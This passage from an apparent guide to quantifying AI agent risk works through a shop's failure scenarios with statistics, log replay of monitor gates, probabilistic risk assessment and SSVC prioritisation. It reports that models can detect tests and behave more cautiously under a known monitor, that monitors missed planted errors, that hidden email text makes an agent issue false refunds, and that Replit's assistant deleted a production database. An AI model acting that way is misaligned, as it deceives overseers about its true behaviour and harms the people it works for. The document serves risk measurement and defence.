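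*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* describes a simple way to check whether a scale is too crude. Under the paper's strictest rule, all 54 attack techniques received the highest feasibility level in all five software projects tested, and improving the projects' security changed none of these ratings. The paper recommends trying a method on a few representative projects first. If more than about 90% of the techniques receive the top level in most of those projects, the rule is too strict to distinguish anything. The shop could apply the same check to the bottom level, which all four of Team 2's scenarios received on its likelihood scale.

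Vague categories are harder to detect because assessors can choose the same label and mean different things by it. Two people may both rate C's likelihood as "rare" when one means once a year and the other once a century. Asking each assessor to write a frequency and a cost beside the label would expose the difference. The shop can also include pairs of scenarios that differ only in the size of the loss, such as a deletion costing 4,000 euros and one costing 400,000. If the assessors agree on the same class for both, the scale is too coarse for the shop's decisions.

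## Estimating likelihood from tests, logs and incidents

Assessors who replace a word such as "rare" with a rate also need an interval that shows how far off the rate could be. The shop estimates that its agent discloses another customer's data once a month (scenario B) and deletes records in bulk 0.01 times a month (scenario C). The second estimate is less certain because the shop has seen disclosures but has never seen a bulk deletion.

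### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the provider runs the agent on 3,000 test tasks and the agent never deletes records in bulk. The true rate of bulk deletion could still be above zero. If each task has an independent chance p of a bulk deletion, the chance of no bulk deletions in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

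**Upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 1 deletion per 1,000 tasks. The shop handles 10,000 tasks a month, so the test is compatible with up to 10 deletions a month. Ten deletions at 400,000 euros each would cost 4 million euros a month, a thousand times the shop's estimate of 4,000 euros.

The shop also learns little from the test about rates between those two. If the agent deleted records once a month, it would still pass all 3,000 runs about 74% of the time. The provider would need about 3 million clean runs to lower the bound to 1 in a million tasks, the rate behind the shop's estimate. The shop's agent would take 25 years to handle that many tasks.

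Public test sets are far smaller. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) released records of 10,796 complete runs of an NVIDIA research agent. If none of those runs contained a particular failure, the bound would be about 1 in 3,600. But only 400 of the runs were ordinary tasks, and 400 clean runs give a bound of about 1 in 130. The rest were simulated attacks, which help to show how often an attempted attack succeeds. To estimate false refunds (A), the shop would also need to know how many hostile emails it receives.

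A failure rate per task is easier to transfer between deployments than a count per month. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day in a system that answers a million queries a day. At the shop, it would happen about once in 100 months. The provider should therefore report failures per task so that each deployer can multiply by its own volume.

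### Why the true bound is usually higher

The rule of three assumes that the test runs are independent and that the test tasks resemble the real ones. Both assumptions often fail.

Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. More sampling also changed the models' ranking. A Llama model looked safer than a Qwen model at first, but less safe after 1,000 answers per request.

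Innocent rewording could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. If the provider made its 3,000 runs by repeating 30 test emails 100 times each, it would learn a lot about those 30 emails but much less about new ones. In the extreme case, where the wording alone determines whether the agent fails, the provider has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1 in 10.

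*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives two reasons why tests miss failures. Real queries may be more likely to cause a failure than test queries, and they often outnumber test queries by orders of magnitude. Zhao and colleagues measured how much starting conditions matter when one agent takes over another's unfinished work. The second agent broke the rules in 17.8% of tests that began in a clean workspace and in 11.5% of real handovers. Tests that began from a saved copy of the handover came within half a percentage point of the real rate. The clean workspace overstated the risk here, but a test database with tidy records and no customers who share a name would probably understate the shop's risk of disclosures.

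Models can also detect when they are being tested. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a workshop of 22 experts worried about this, and about developers gaming tests or underreporting the results. Even a small cue can matter. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a gate ended a run whenever a monitoring model rated the agent's next action as too risky. When the prompt told the agent about the gate, the share of runs that ended this way rose by about 7 percentage points. If an agent acts more cautiously whenever it detects a test, more test runs will not correct the estimate.

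### Getting more from fewer runs

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate, from fewer runs, how often a rare failure occurs. They alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, then collect answers from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the altered model would.

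Suppose an altered version of the shop's agent deletes records in 1 run out of 10, and each of those runs is 100,000 times less likely with the original agent. The estimated chance that the original agent deletes records in a given run is then 0.1 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in a million.

In tests by Angell and colleagues, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With the same saving, the shop's agent would need 150,000 to 300,000 runs instead of 3 million. The method requires access to the model's internals, which the shop lacks and the provider may lack if it builds on another company's model. The researchers tested it on single answers, not long chains of actions.

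Teams that compare such methods need a way to score estimates of very small rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite even if a method estimates exactly zero, and that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. Penalising underestimates more would suit C, where an underestimate could lead to the shop losing its customer database.

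### What logs can show

Logs record real tasks, so they avoid most of the problems with test conditions. Suppose the shop's logs show three disclosures in three months, over 30,000 tasks. The best estimate is one a month, but chance could have strongly affected a count that small.

Intervals for counts of independent events are usually calculated with the Poisson distribution. The lower limit, 0.62 disclosures in three months, is the average at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit, 8.77, is the average at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by three gives about 0.2 to 2.9 disclosures a month. At 3,000 euros each, they cost 620 to 8,770 euros a month.

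The table does the same for the other scenarios, assuming that the logs match the shop's estimates. For C, it uses the rule of three because the logs contain no deletions.

| Scenario | Events in 30,000 tasks | 95% interval, times a month | Expected cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pays a false refund | 15 | 2.8 to 8.2 | 420 to 1,240 euros |
| B: discloses a customer's data | 3 | 0.2 to 2.9 | 620 to 8,770 euros |
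| C: deletes records in bulk | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 400,000 euros |
| D: refuses a valid refund | 150 | 42 to 59 | 1,690 to 2,350 euros |

The logs give a precise estimate for D. They cannot show whether B costs more than D, so the shop's decision rule has to cover overlapping intervals. For C, the logs cover ten times as many tasks as the provider's test did, so the upper bound is ten times lower, but it is still too high to be of much use.

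Waiting for more data narrows the interval slowly. For B, 30 disclosures in 300,000 tasks would narrow it to between 0.7 and 1.4 a month, but that would take two and a half years, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then.

The intervals account only for random variation in the count. If one faulty template caused all three disclosures, the events were not independent and the interval for B is too narrow. The shop may also have missed some disclosures, since a customer who receives a stranger's address might delete the email without reporting it. If the shop notices only half of its disclosures, the corrected interval is about 0.4 to 5.8 a month.

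Automatic monitoring may not find the missing cases. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports 220 runs of an auditing agent, some on documents with planted errors. The monitors could not distinguish those runs from the clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. The agent was an early version with known defects, so a more mature one might be easier to monitor. Checking by hand is slow. Even if an employee read 300 random tasks and found no unreported disclosures, by the rule of three the rate could still be up to 1%, or 100 a month.

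### What logs can show about a change

The shop may want to know how a new safeguard would change the rates, but its logs only record how the agent behaved without it. Zhao and colleagues' AGENT-RISK, published in October 2026, works out how much existing logs can show about such a change.

The method replays each logged run under the proposed rule. If the rule would have led to the same decisions throughout, the deployer keeps the logged result. If it would have stopped the run, the deployer uses a value it set in advance for stopped runs. If the run would have continued differently, the log does not contain the result, and the deployer needs either new evidence or a worst-case bound.

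Zhao and colleagues tested the method on an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. They considered two gates that would refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. They would approve a gate only if its 95% bounds showed a harm rate of at most 25% and a success rate of at least 37%. They could not decide on either gate from a log of 7,200 runs, because the gates would have created situations that the log did not contain.

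| Rate of harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible range from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log plus targeted reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Decline | Approve |

The researchers had also saved the state of the sandbox before every action the monitor scored as risky. For each gate, they reran only the runs it would have blocked, starting from the saved states. The reruns led to the same decisions as live runs of both gates, and took half as many agent calls as the smallest live test that would reach those decisions reliably.

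Reruns save calls only if the log already exists. If the calls needed to create it also count, the live test uses a little under half as many calls as logging and rerunning combined. The shop's agent produces logs anyway, so reruns could save the shop money, but only if it had saved the states before anyone proposed the change. Saving them took 441 gigabytes in the experiment, although the researchers later calculated that 173 would have been enough to answer the question about harm.

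Missing details in a log can make an agent look more dangerous than it is. On a separate log of 300 runs, the researchers could certify that a gate that stops risky runs would keep harm at or below 6.4%. When they removed the record of when each harm occurred, the lowest ceiling they could certify rose to 15.9%. Suppose the shop's log records only that a task included a disclosure and that the monitor raised an alarm. Stopping the task at the alarm would have prevented the disclosure only if the alarm came first. Without the times, the shop has to assume that the disclosure came first.

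For this kind of replay, the shop should record the monitor's score, the harm and the cost at each step. If it might rerun the agent, it also needs the exact inputs, the random seeds and the settings of the server that runs the model. It doesn't need to record the gate's decisions, because it can recalculate them from the scores.

An old log can become almost useless when the model changes. Zhao and colleagues gave a newer model the inputs from 99 logged runs, and it reproduced none of them, so the log couldn't be used to estimate the newer model's risks. They estimated that the newer model would reproduce at most 3.7% of runs. The rule of three would give 3.0%, because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, while they split it between two. A report should therefore state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided. The shop should also start a new count whenever the model version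 changes.

The agents in the experiments all came from one family of open-weight models and were not trying to evade oversight. Their rates of harm were also far higher than the shop's. A log of 7,200 tasks from the shop would almost certainly contain no bulk deletions to replay.

### What incident reports can show

Other organisations' failures provide only limited evidence of how likely an event as rare as C is. Public collections such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker gather reports of harm involving AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, such records often show that an incident happened but give little detail about the tools or abilities involved. Estimates of the damage vary widely between sources, and it can be hard to tell how far the AI, rather than a person, was responsible. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. Some failures never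 become public, since developers prefer to publicise their successes.

Even a complete list of incidents would give a rate only if somebody also counted the tasks. Suppose a database lists 12 bulk deletions by agents in a year. If those agents handled 12 million tasks, the rate is 1 in a million, and C costs the shop an expected 4,000 euros a month. If they handled 12 billion, the rate is 1 in a billion and the expected cost is 4 euros a month. A rise from 12 incidents to 24 could mean that agents have become more dangerous, or only that twice as many companies use them.

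An incident proves that a harm can happen. After Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, no team could reasonably rate such a deletion as impossible. But one example shows only that the rate is above zero, which does not justify the likelihood score of 4 out of 5 that GovTech Singapore's framework gives such deletions. Incident reports can also help teams estimate impact, for instance by showing how long a company took to restore its records.

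The absence of incidents can be informative. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) find reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust statistics, but note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their frequency. This reasoning works because a biological attack would be hard to overlook. It would not work for incidents that can easily go unreported, such as a shop losing its database and restoring it from a backup.

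### Calculating a rare event from its steps

Engineers have long had to estimate failure rates that they cannot measure directly. Murray and colleagues cite a US aviation rule requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with test flights alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the system's parts, a method called probabilistic risk assessment.

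Jackson and colleagues trace the large-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment to a 1975 US study of nuclear reactors, which combined fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Analysts assign a probability to each branch and combine the probabilities.

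Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why likelihood is harder to estimate for AI. An engineer can look up how often a type of circuit breaker fails, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system can also fail in new ways, and an update can change how it makes decisions. The adapted method therefore requires assessors to estimate probability in bands, typically an order of magnitude wide, instead of giving exact figures, and to write down their evidence and assumptions.

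*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the resulting scales, with likelihood levels from 0 to 8 and severity levels from 1 (marginal) to 6 (globally catastrophic). The shop's four scenarios would probably all be near the bottom of a scale that ends in global catastrophe, so the shop would have to define its own bands. The method also combines the two levels in a matrix, which has the drawbacks of any grid.

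Murray and colleagues go further and put a number on every step:

**Risk = how often the chain starts × the probability of each later step × the harm**

Each probability applies only to cases where the earlier steps have already happened. The table shows an invented chain for C.

| Step | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A task requires the agent to delete a record | 100 a month | Logs |
| The agent drafts a request that covers far too many records | 1 in 100 | 10 cases in 1,000 test runs |
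| The agent fails to correct the request before running it | 1 in 100 | An expert's estimate |
| The shop loses the records | 400,000 euros | An estimate of recovery costs |

Multiplying the first three rows gives 0.01 deletions a month, and multiplying that by the last row gives a cost of 4,000 euros a month. The third row is uncertain because the tests produced only ten faulty requests. The agent corrected all ten, which leaves an upper bound of about 1 in 4 on the share it fails to correct. At that bound, and with the other estimates unchanged, C would cost about 100,000 euros a month. This is still far below the upper bound of 4 million from the 3,000 general tests, because all 1,000 of these runs tested the dangerous kind of task.

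A chain covers only the paths that somebody thought of, so this one leaves out an attacker who makes the agent delete records. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives the wrong result if the assessor treats related steps as independent. For example, the misunderstanding that leads the agent to draft a faulty request may also stop it from noticing the fault. Zhao and colleagues observed a similar effect when one agent took over from another. Both agents broke the rules in 8.5% of runs, whereas multiplying their separate rates gave about 2%.

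Murray and colleagues advise against splitting a step when data already exist for its outcome, because each new step can add error. The shop should therefore take the rates for A, B and D from its logs and build a chain only for C.

### How far to trust expert numbers

The least-supported figure in C's chain came from an expert. If it were ten times lower, C would move from first place to last.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, the researchers recruited nine security experts. The experts looked at tasks from tests of AI hacking skills and estimated, for each task, how an AI that could solve it, but nothing harder, would change each part of the attack. Every expert made 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others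 and then revised them. The researchers then drew values at random from the resulting distributions thousands of times to get a distribution for the total risk.

Some answers made little sense. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attackers without AI. Another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty. The researchers also had a language model play five security specialists. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened these gaps, and the human and simulated experts' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ more than tenfold. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

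Expert reviewers can catch some errors in probability estimates. While developing the method, the researchers secretly changed both the probability and the stated reason for 3 of the 12 estimates they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This small test was possible only because the estimates included probabilities and reasons rather than just the word "unlikely".

Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, are more critical. They argue that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate them, and that researchers rely on experts partly because existing tests do not measure the inputs to risk models. Using language models as experts is also circular when they are part of the technology being assessed. Nobody has been able to check models of catastrophic risk against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened. Models of ordinary agent failures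 have similar gaps. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) presents a model that still relies on values assigned by experts and treats several of its terms as independent.

A rough number can still be good enough for ranking. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give different estimates of the damage but the same result for which safeguard helps most. Unlike researchers of catastrophes, the shop can also check its experts' estimates against logged counts. Before an expert sees the logs, the shop can ask for ranges for the monthly numbers of false refunds, disclosures and wrongful refusals. If the counts fall outside those ranges, the shop should widen the same expert's range for C.

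The provider can also replace the expert's figure with a test. It could start each run from a saved state in which the agent has just drafted a faulty request, rather than wait for the agent to draft one. If the agent corrected the request in all 300 runs, the rule of three would put the chance of failure at no more than 1 in 100. With the other estimates unchanged, this path would cost at most 4,000 euros a month, and the provider would not need 3 million runs to establish that limit.

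## Setting limits, ordering the risks and updating the order

If the shop estimates that disclosures cost an expected 3,000 euros a month, someone still has to decide whether that is too much and whether to deal with disclosures before the other three scenarios.

### Setting limits before seeing the scores

The shop should write its risk acceptability criteria, or limits, before anyone scores the scenarios. Otherwise, a team that knows scenario C costs an expected 4,000 euros a month can set the limit at 5,000 to avoid work. If the shop later has a good reason to change a limit, it should record the reason and apply the new limit to every scenario.

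The assessors should not set the limits, because a limit is a decision about how much harm to allow. The finance director knows how much money the shop can afford to lose. She has less standing to decide how many customers' addresses it may disclose, since the customers bear that harm. The shop could divide the work like this.

| Harm | Who bears it | Limit | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular losses of money | The shop or its customers | 3,500 euros a month for each scenario | Finance director |
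| A single large loss | The shop | 100,000 euros | Owners |
| Disclosure of personal data | Customers | 1 in 5,000 tasks | Data protection officer |
| Unequal refusals | Customers | No group's rate more than twice that of other customers | Head of customer service, with legal advice |

Whether a limit is set per task or per month matters when volume changes. A limit of one disclosure in 5,000 tasks allows two a month at the shop's current volume, but six a month if the volume triples. A monthly limit would hold the total harm steady, so the agent's disclosure rate per task would have to fall to a third if the volume tripled.

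Each limit also has to specify whether it applies to the best estimate or the upper bound. B's best estimate, 1 disclosure in 10,000 tasks, is within the limit, but its upper bound, about 1 in 3,400, is not. Suppose the shop applies its limits to best estimates and investigates any risk whose upper bound is over the limit.

### Four decision rules

Four decision rules are useful here, and they don't agree on which of the shop's risks comes first.

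| Rule | When it suits | First at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | The organisation can measure the losses and absorb them | C |
| Ceiling on the worst credible loss | One event could ruin the organisation | C |
| Veto for named harms | Money cannot make good the harm, or the law forbids it | D, if the refusals fall unequally |
| Decision tree | Attackers may act before anyone can estimate a rate | A |

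Expected loss ranks the scenarios C, B, D, A. It works well for A and D, which happen so often that most months resemble the average. But under C, the shop would lose nothing in most months and 400,000 euros in one, which a business with 200,000 euros in the bank might not survive.

A ceiling on the worst credible loss applies regardless of how often that loss is expected. Only C exceeds the shop's ceiling of 100,000 euros. But "credible" needs a test, because an assessor can imagine a loss above the ceiling for any scenario. In B, for example, the agent might send a stranger the whole customer database. The shop could count a loss as credible if it has happened to a comparable organisation, or if someone has demonstrated every step that leads to it. C's loss meets this test because Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database.

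A veto puts a named harm at the top of the ranking, or takes the agent out of use, however small the loss. Dayos applies a veto to actions when it bars its agent from making security changes. A veto that requires a failure rate of zero is impossible to verify, since even 3,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000 tasks. The shop should instead set a limit it can check, such as a permission the agent must not have or a maximum gap between groups. The list of vetoes also has to be short, because vetoing every disclosure and every wrongful refusal would leave little to rank.

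The shop can combine these rules if it sets their order in advance. It could apply the vetoes, then the ceiling, and then rank the remaining risks by expected loss. If D's refusals do fall unequally, D and C go into the top class, followed by B and then A.

### Walking a finding through a decision tree

A decision tree is a short set of questions with fixed answers, in which each combination of answers leads to a priority. A well-developed example for software flaws is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*.

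The version for deployers appears in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*. CERT/CC is the institute's centre for coordinating responses to software flaws. Its tree has four questions, 72 combinations of answers and four possible priorities:

- **Defer:** do nothing for now.
- **Scheduled:** act during regular maintenance.
- **Out-of-cycle:** act at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary.
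- **Immediate:** put all resources into the fix, and pause normal operations if necessary.

Suppose the shop finds that its agent obeys instructions hidden in emails, the flaw behind A, and the provider offers an update that fixes it.

| Question | Possible answers | Shop's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are attackers exploiting the flaw? | None, public proof of concept, active | Active | They obtain about five false refunds a month |
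| How exposed is the system? | Small, controlled, open | Open | Anyone can email the shop |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | No, yes | Yes | A script can send the same hidden text many times |
| How badly would it affect safety and the organisation's mission? | Low, medium, high, very high | Low | Nobody gets hurt and the shop keeps running |

This combination gives "out-of-cycle", so the shop should install the update before its next regular maintenance.

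The flaw behind C, in the agent's database tool, gets a lower priority. A researcher has published a way to exploit it, but no attacker is known to have done so. If losing the records stopped one essential function, the impact would be medium, and the tree rates every flaw with medium impact and a public proof of concept as "scheduled". C's expected loss is more than five times A's, but the tree gives more weight to attacks already under way. That makes sense for a flaw like A's, because an attacker who gets five refunds this month may try for 500 next month.

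Assessors can still disagree about the answers. CERT/CC's definition of "active" requires reliable evidence of real attacks and mentions credible public reporting. An assessor who accepts the shop's own logs as evidence would choose "active", but one who insists on public reports would choose "public proof of concept", which would lower the priority to "scheduled".

Assessors can also disagree about where to count a safeguard. Suppose an employee approves every refund. In a guide to its version of the tree, CISA (2022) advises answering "no" to the question about automation if there is at least one effective barrier. An assessor who followed this advice would lower A's priority to "scheduled". Another might instead record the approval as a change in exposure, from open to controlled, which would leave the priority at "out-of-cycle".

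CERT/CC's *Human Impact* includes both written definitions and a lookup table, and they conflict for four of the 16 combinations of safety and mission impact. For example, if a flaw causes major injuries and stops one essential function, its impact is high by the definitions but medium by the table. If attackers are already exploiting that flaw automatically on an open system, its priority is "immediate" under the definitions but "out-of-cycle" under the table. The conflict doesn't affect the shop's findings because their safety impact is negligible.

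CERT/CC tested whether analysts agreed, which the designers of most scoring systems for agents have not done. In CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, six analysts separately assessed nine flaws using the same information sheets. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two assessors, was 0.81 for exploitation, which the analysts could look up, but only 0.12 for safety impact and 0.15 for mission impact, which they had to imagine. It was 0.30 for the deployer's final priority. Five of the six analysts had helped to write the system, which probably raised their agreement. CERT/CC revised the questions afterwards but did not repeat the trial before publishing the first version.

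Organisations can adapt the tree to their own limits. CERT/CC assumed a moderate tolerance for risk, and its *Risk Tolerance and Response Priority* encourages users with a different tolerance to change the priorities. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* recommends keeping the questions and definitions unchanged, so that two teams can trace a disagreement to a particular row. It also suggests that a tree with four outcomes may be too big once it has 60 combinations of answers. The deployer tree has 72, and 42 of them give "scheduled", so assessors may gather details that don't affect the result.

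A 2026 CISA directive now requires US federal civilian agencies to apply similar criteria. They must prioritize security updates by exposure, known exploitation, automation and technical impact. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction* reports that the directive shortens the time allowed for fixes to three days.

For AI agents, Huang and colleagues propose in AAGATE that a supervising agent feed AIVSS scores into a decision tree inspired by SSVC, which would select a response such as tracking, alerting or quarantine. The response would then depend on the AIVSS ratings, which can differ between assessors. The shop's two assessors gave the same flaw 8.4 and 9.0.

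### Unfair refusals

D has no attacker, so SSVC is of little use for it. D's cost is also small and well measured, but any unfairness is harder to establish.

In the earlier example, customers who write in a second language received 30 of the month's 50 wrongful refusals, and the gap in rates per task far exceeded the shop's limit. But if these customers made 600 of the month's 1,000 valid refund requests, the agent wrongly refused 5% of valid requests in both groups (30 of 600 and 20 of 400). Valid requests are the better base for this limit, because only a valid request can end in a wrongful refusal. The shop should specify this base in the criterion before it looks at the figures.

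Small counts can also mislead. If a group makes a tenth of the valid requests and the shop has recorded only five wrongful refusals, chance alone will put two or more of them in that group about 8% of the time. The shop would need to review more refusals before drawing a conclusion.

If the gap is real, D exceeds its limit and joins the top class, although it still costs only 2,000 euros a month.

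### One weighted score or several lists

The shop could instead convert unfairness into money and keep a single ranking. Suppose the gap is real and the shop multiplies the 40-euro harm by a weight for each of the 30 refusals in the disadvantaged group. The other 20 refusals still count as 40 euros each, or 800 euros in total.

| Weight | D's monthly score | D's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | Third, after C and B |
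| 2 | 3,200 | Second, after C |
| 3 | 4,400 | First |

The argument for a single score is that the shop has one budget and must compare different harms anyway. If it publishes its weights, readers can see how it compared them, and a second assessor can apply the same weights and get the same order. Combining harms may also match how people already think. CERT/CC merged safety and mission impact into one question after early users reported that organisations tended to treat them as a single factor.

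But logs can't establish whether the weight should be 2 or 3, and whether D comes first depends on that choice. The total can also fall while the agent treats one group worse. Separate lists for money, privacy and fair treatment would reveal this, and experts in each area could assess them.

With three lists, however, the shop has three top risks and still has to choose between them. If a manager chooses informally, the shop is using a weighting that nobody has written down. The shop could instead put every risk that exceeds its own limit into the top class, then apply a written tie-break, such as putting harm to customers before harm to the shop. The shop then doesn't have to decide exactly how many euros a given amount of unfairness is worth, although the tie-break is still a value judgement.

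### When the intervals overlap

On the money list, the best estimates rank the scenarios C, B, D, A, but the intervals from the logs support little of that order, because only one of the six pairs, D and A, has intervals that don't overlap.

The shop can report classes of equal priority instead of a full ranking. In CERT/CC's *Items With the Same Priority*, an organisation with three "scheduled" flaws may fix them in any order. CERT/CC contrasts this with CVSS, whose decimal scores suggest more precision than assessors achieve. Their errors are around 1.5 to 2.5 points, enough to cover the whole medium band from 4.0 to 6.9. CERT/CC's own outcomes seem to have a similar problem, since analysts in its trial sometimes ended up two priorities apart on the same flaw, although CERT/CC argues that qualitative definitions prevent this.

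The shop could form the classes by setting a boundary in advance, say 5,000 euros a month, and classifying each risk by its upper bound. C and B, with upper bounds of 400,000 and 8,770 euros, would be in the upper class, and D and A in the lower one, with a note that D comes before A. Under this rule a risk can rank high because nobody has studied it, but that at least gives the team a reason to study it. Grouping risks by overlap alone would work poorly. B overlaps with both A and D, so all three would be in one class, even though D clearly costs more than A.

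The team can also look for the evidence most likely to change the order. More logs would barely change D's interval, which is already narrow, and B would need years of logs. For C, the shop could test its backups, perhaps in a day. If they work, the harm from each deletion could fall from 400,000 euros to the cost of restoring the records. The backup test should therefore come first. Before collecting any evidence, the team should ask which results would change the order, and postpone the work if none would.

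### Settling the order through redesign

A redesign can settle the order of two risks even if nobody knows how often the agent fails. The provider's 3,000 clean test runs did not rule out 10 bulk deletions a month, which would cost 4 million euros. Suppose the shop adds automatic restoration, which cuts the cost of each deletion to 50 euros. Ten deletions would then cost 500 euros, less than B's lower bound of 620, so B would rank above C even with the most deletions consistent with the test and the fewest disclosures consistent with the logs. With the logs' tighter bound of one deletion a month, C would cost at most 50 euros and rank last.

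This assumes that restoration always works. If a failed restoration still costs 400,000 euros, then at 10 deletions a month restoration could fail at most about once in 33,000 deletions before C's upper bound passed 620 euros. At one deletion a month, it could fail about once in 700. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 2,100 clean restorations to show that restoration fails no more than once in 700 deletions, and it could automate those tests on a copy of the database. Without restoration, getting C's upper bound down to 620 euros would take about 19 million clean runs of the agent.

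Safeguards can also lapse. CERT/CC warns that a firewall rule reduces exposure only until someone changes it. Restoring from backups would no longer protect the shop if someone later gave the agent permission to delete them.

### The order of the risks and the order of the work

The shop doesn't have to fix its largest risk first. CISA's guide records how difficult a flaw is to mitigate, but the difficulty doesn't change the flaw's priority. The shop can likewise keep separate lists of risks and remedies. The figures below are invented.

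| Remedy | Risk it reduces | Saving a month | One-off cost | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block emails that contain hidden text | A | 600 euros | 300 euros | Two weeks |
| Check customer numbers before replying | B | 1,000 euros | 12,000 euros | A year |

The shop might well block hidden text first, even though A is a smaller risk than B and stays below it on the list.

Remedies have their own risks. CERT/CC distinguishes the risk of leaving a flaw in place from the risk of changing a working system. If the filter on hidden text also blocked 20 valid refund requests a month, it would add 800 euros to D and save only 600 on A.

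### When to rank the risks again

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework adds advice on managing changes, because a small change can have a large effect, especially in a complex system. The shop could agree in advance which changes require a new ranking and what to reassess after each one.

| Change | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| Model | Every failure rate, with a new count in the logs |
| Tools | New scenarios for each new action, such as sending attachments |
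| Permissions | The worst credible loss, and whether the safeguards still work |
| Memory | Disclosures between sessions, and attacks that take effect in a later task |
| Volume | Monthly totals, and whether they still meet the limits |
| A new connected agent | Paths to harm that involve both agents |

A change in volume may push a risk over its limit without changing the order of the risks. If the shop handled three times as many tasks, B, C and D would probably each cost three times as much. D would then cost 6,000 euros a month, over the limit of 3,500. The cost of A might not grow at the same rate, because it depends on how many attackers email the shop.

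Other events should also trigger a review. IMDA advises organisations to reassess risks when monitoring reveals an anomaly. CERT/CC points out that a software rollback can bring back a previously fixed flaw. The shop should also redo the ranking regularly, perhaps every three months, in case the provider changes the model without notice.

### What to record

Another assessor can repeat the ranking only if the shop keeps the inputs and the reasoning as well as the final list. The record should contain:

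- the full text of each scenario, including the safeguards it assumes;
- the model version, tools, permissions, memory settings and monthly volume;
- the limits, who set them and when;
- the version of the scales and decision rules, and the sequence in which the team applied them;
- each assessor's original ratings, with the evidence for them;
- each estimate with its interval, including whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided;
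- any change that a manager made to the resulting order, with the reason;
- the separate list of remedies and their costs.

CERT/CC's trial offers a good model for recording ratings. The analysts wrote down the evidence for every answer, and when a discussion changed their minds, they added the new answer and evidence without erasing the old ones. CERT/CC also publishes a machine-readable format with fields for an identifier, a role, a timestamp, the version and the selected answers.

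Dates matter most for facts that can change quickly. CISA recommends a timestamp on every answer about whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. It also doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer and instead makes the most reasonable assumption based on past events. If the shop does the same, it should mark each assumption in the record, so that the next assessor doesn't mistake a guess about the backups for a test result.

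## Why standards leave the ranking open and what they could specify

With a good record, another assessor can repeat the shop's ranking. But a competitor running the same agent could keep an equally good record of a different method, and nobody could compare the two results. To make them comparable, a standards body, regulator, certifier or insurer would have to set shared rules. Most of the reasons standards writers have for holding back are reasons against fixing one acceptable level of risk for everyone, and they are much weaker as reasons against fixing how organisations describe, score and check their risks.

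### The arguments for leaving the method open

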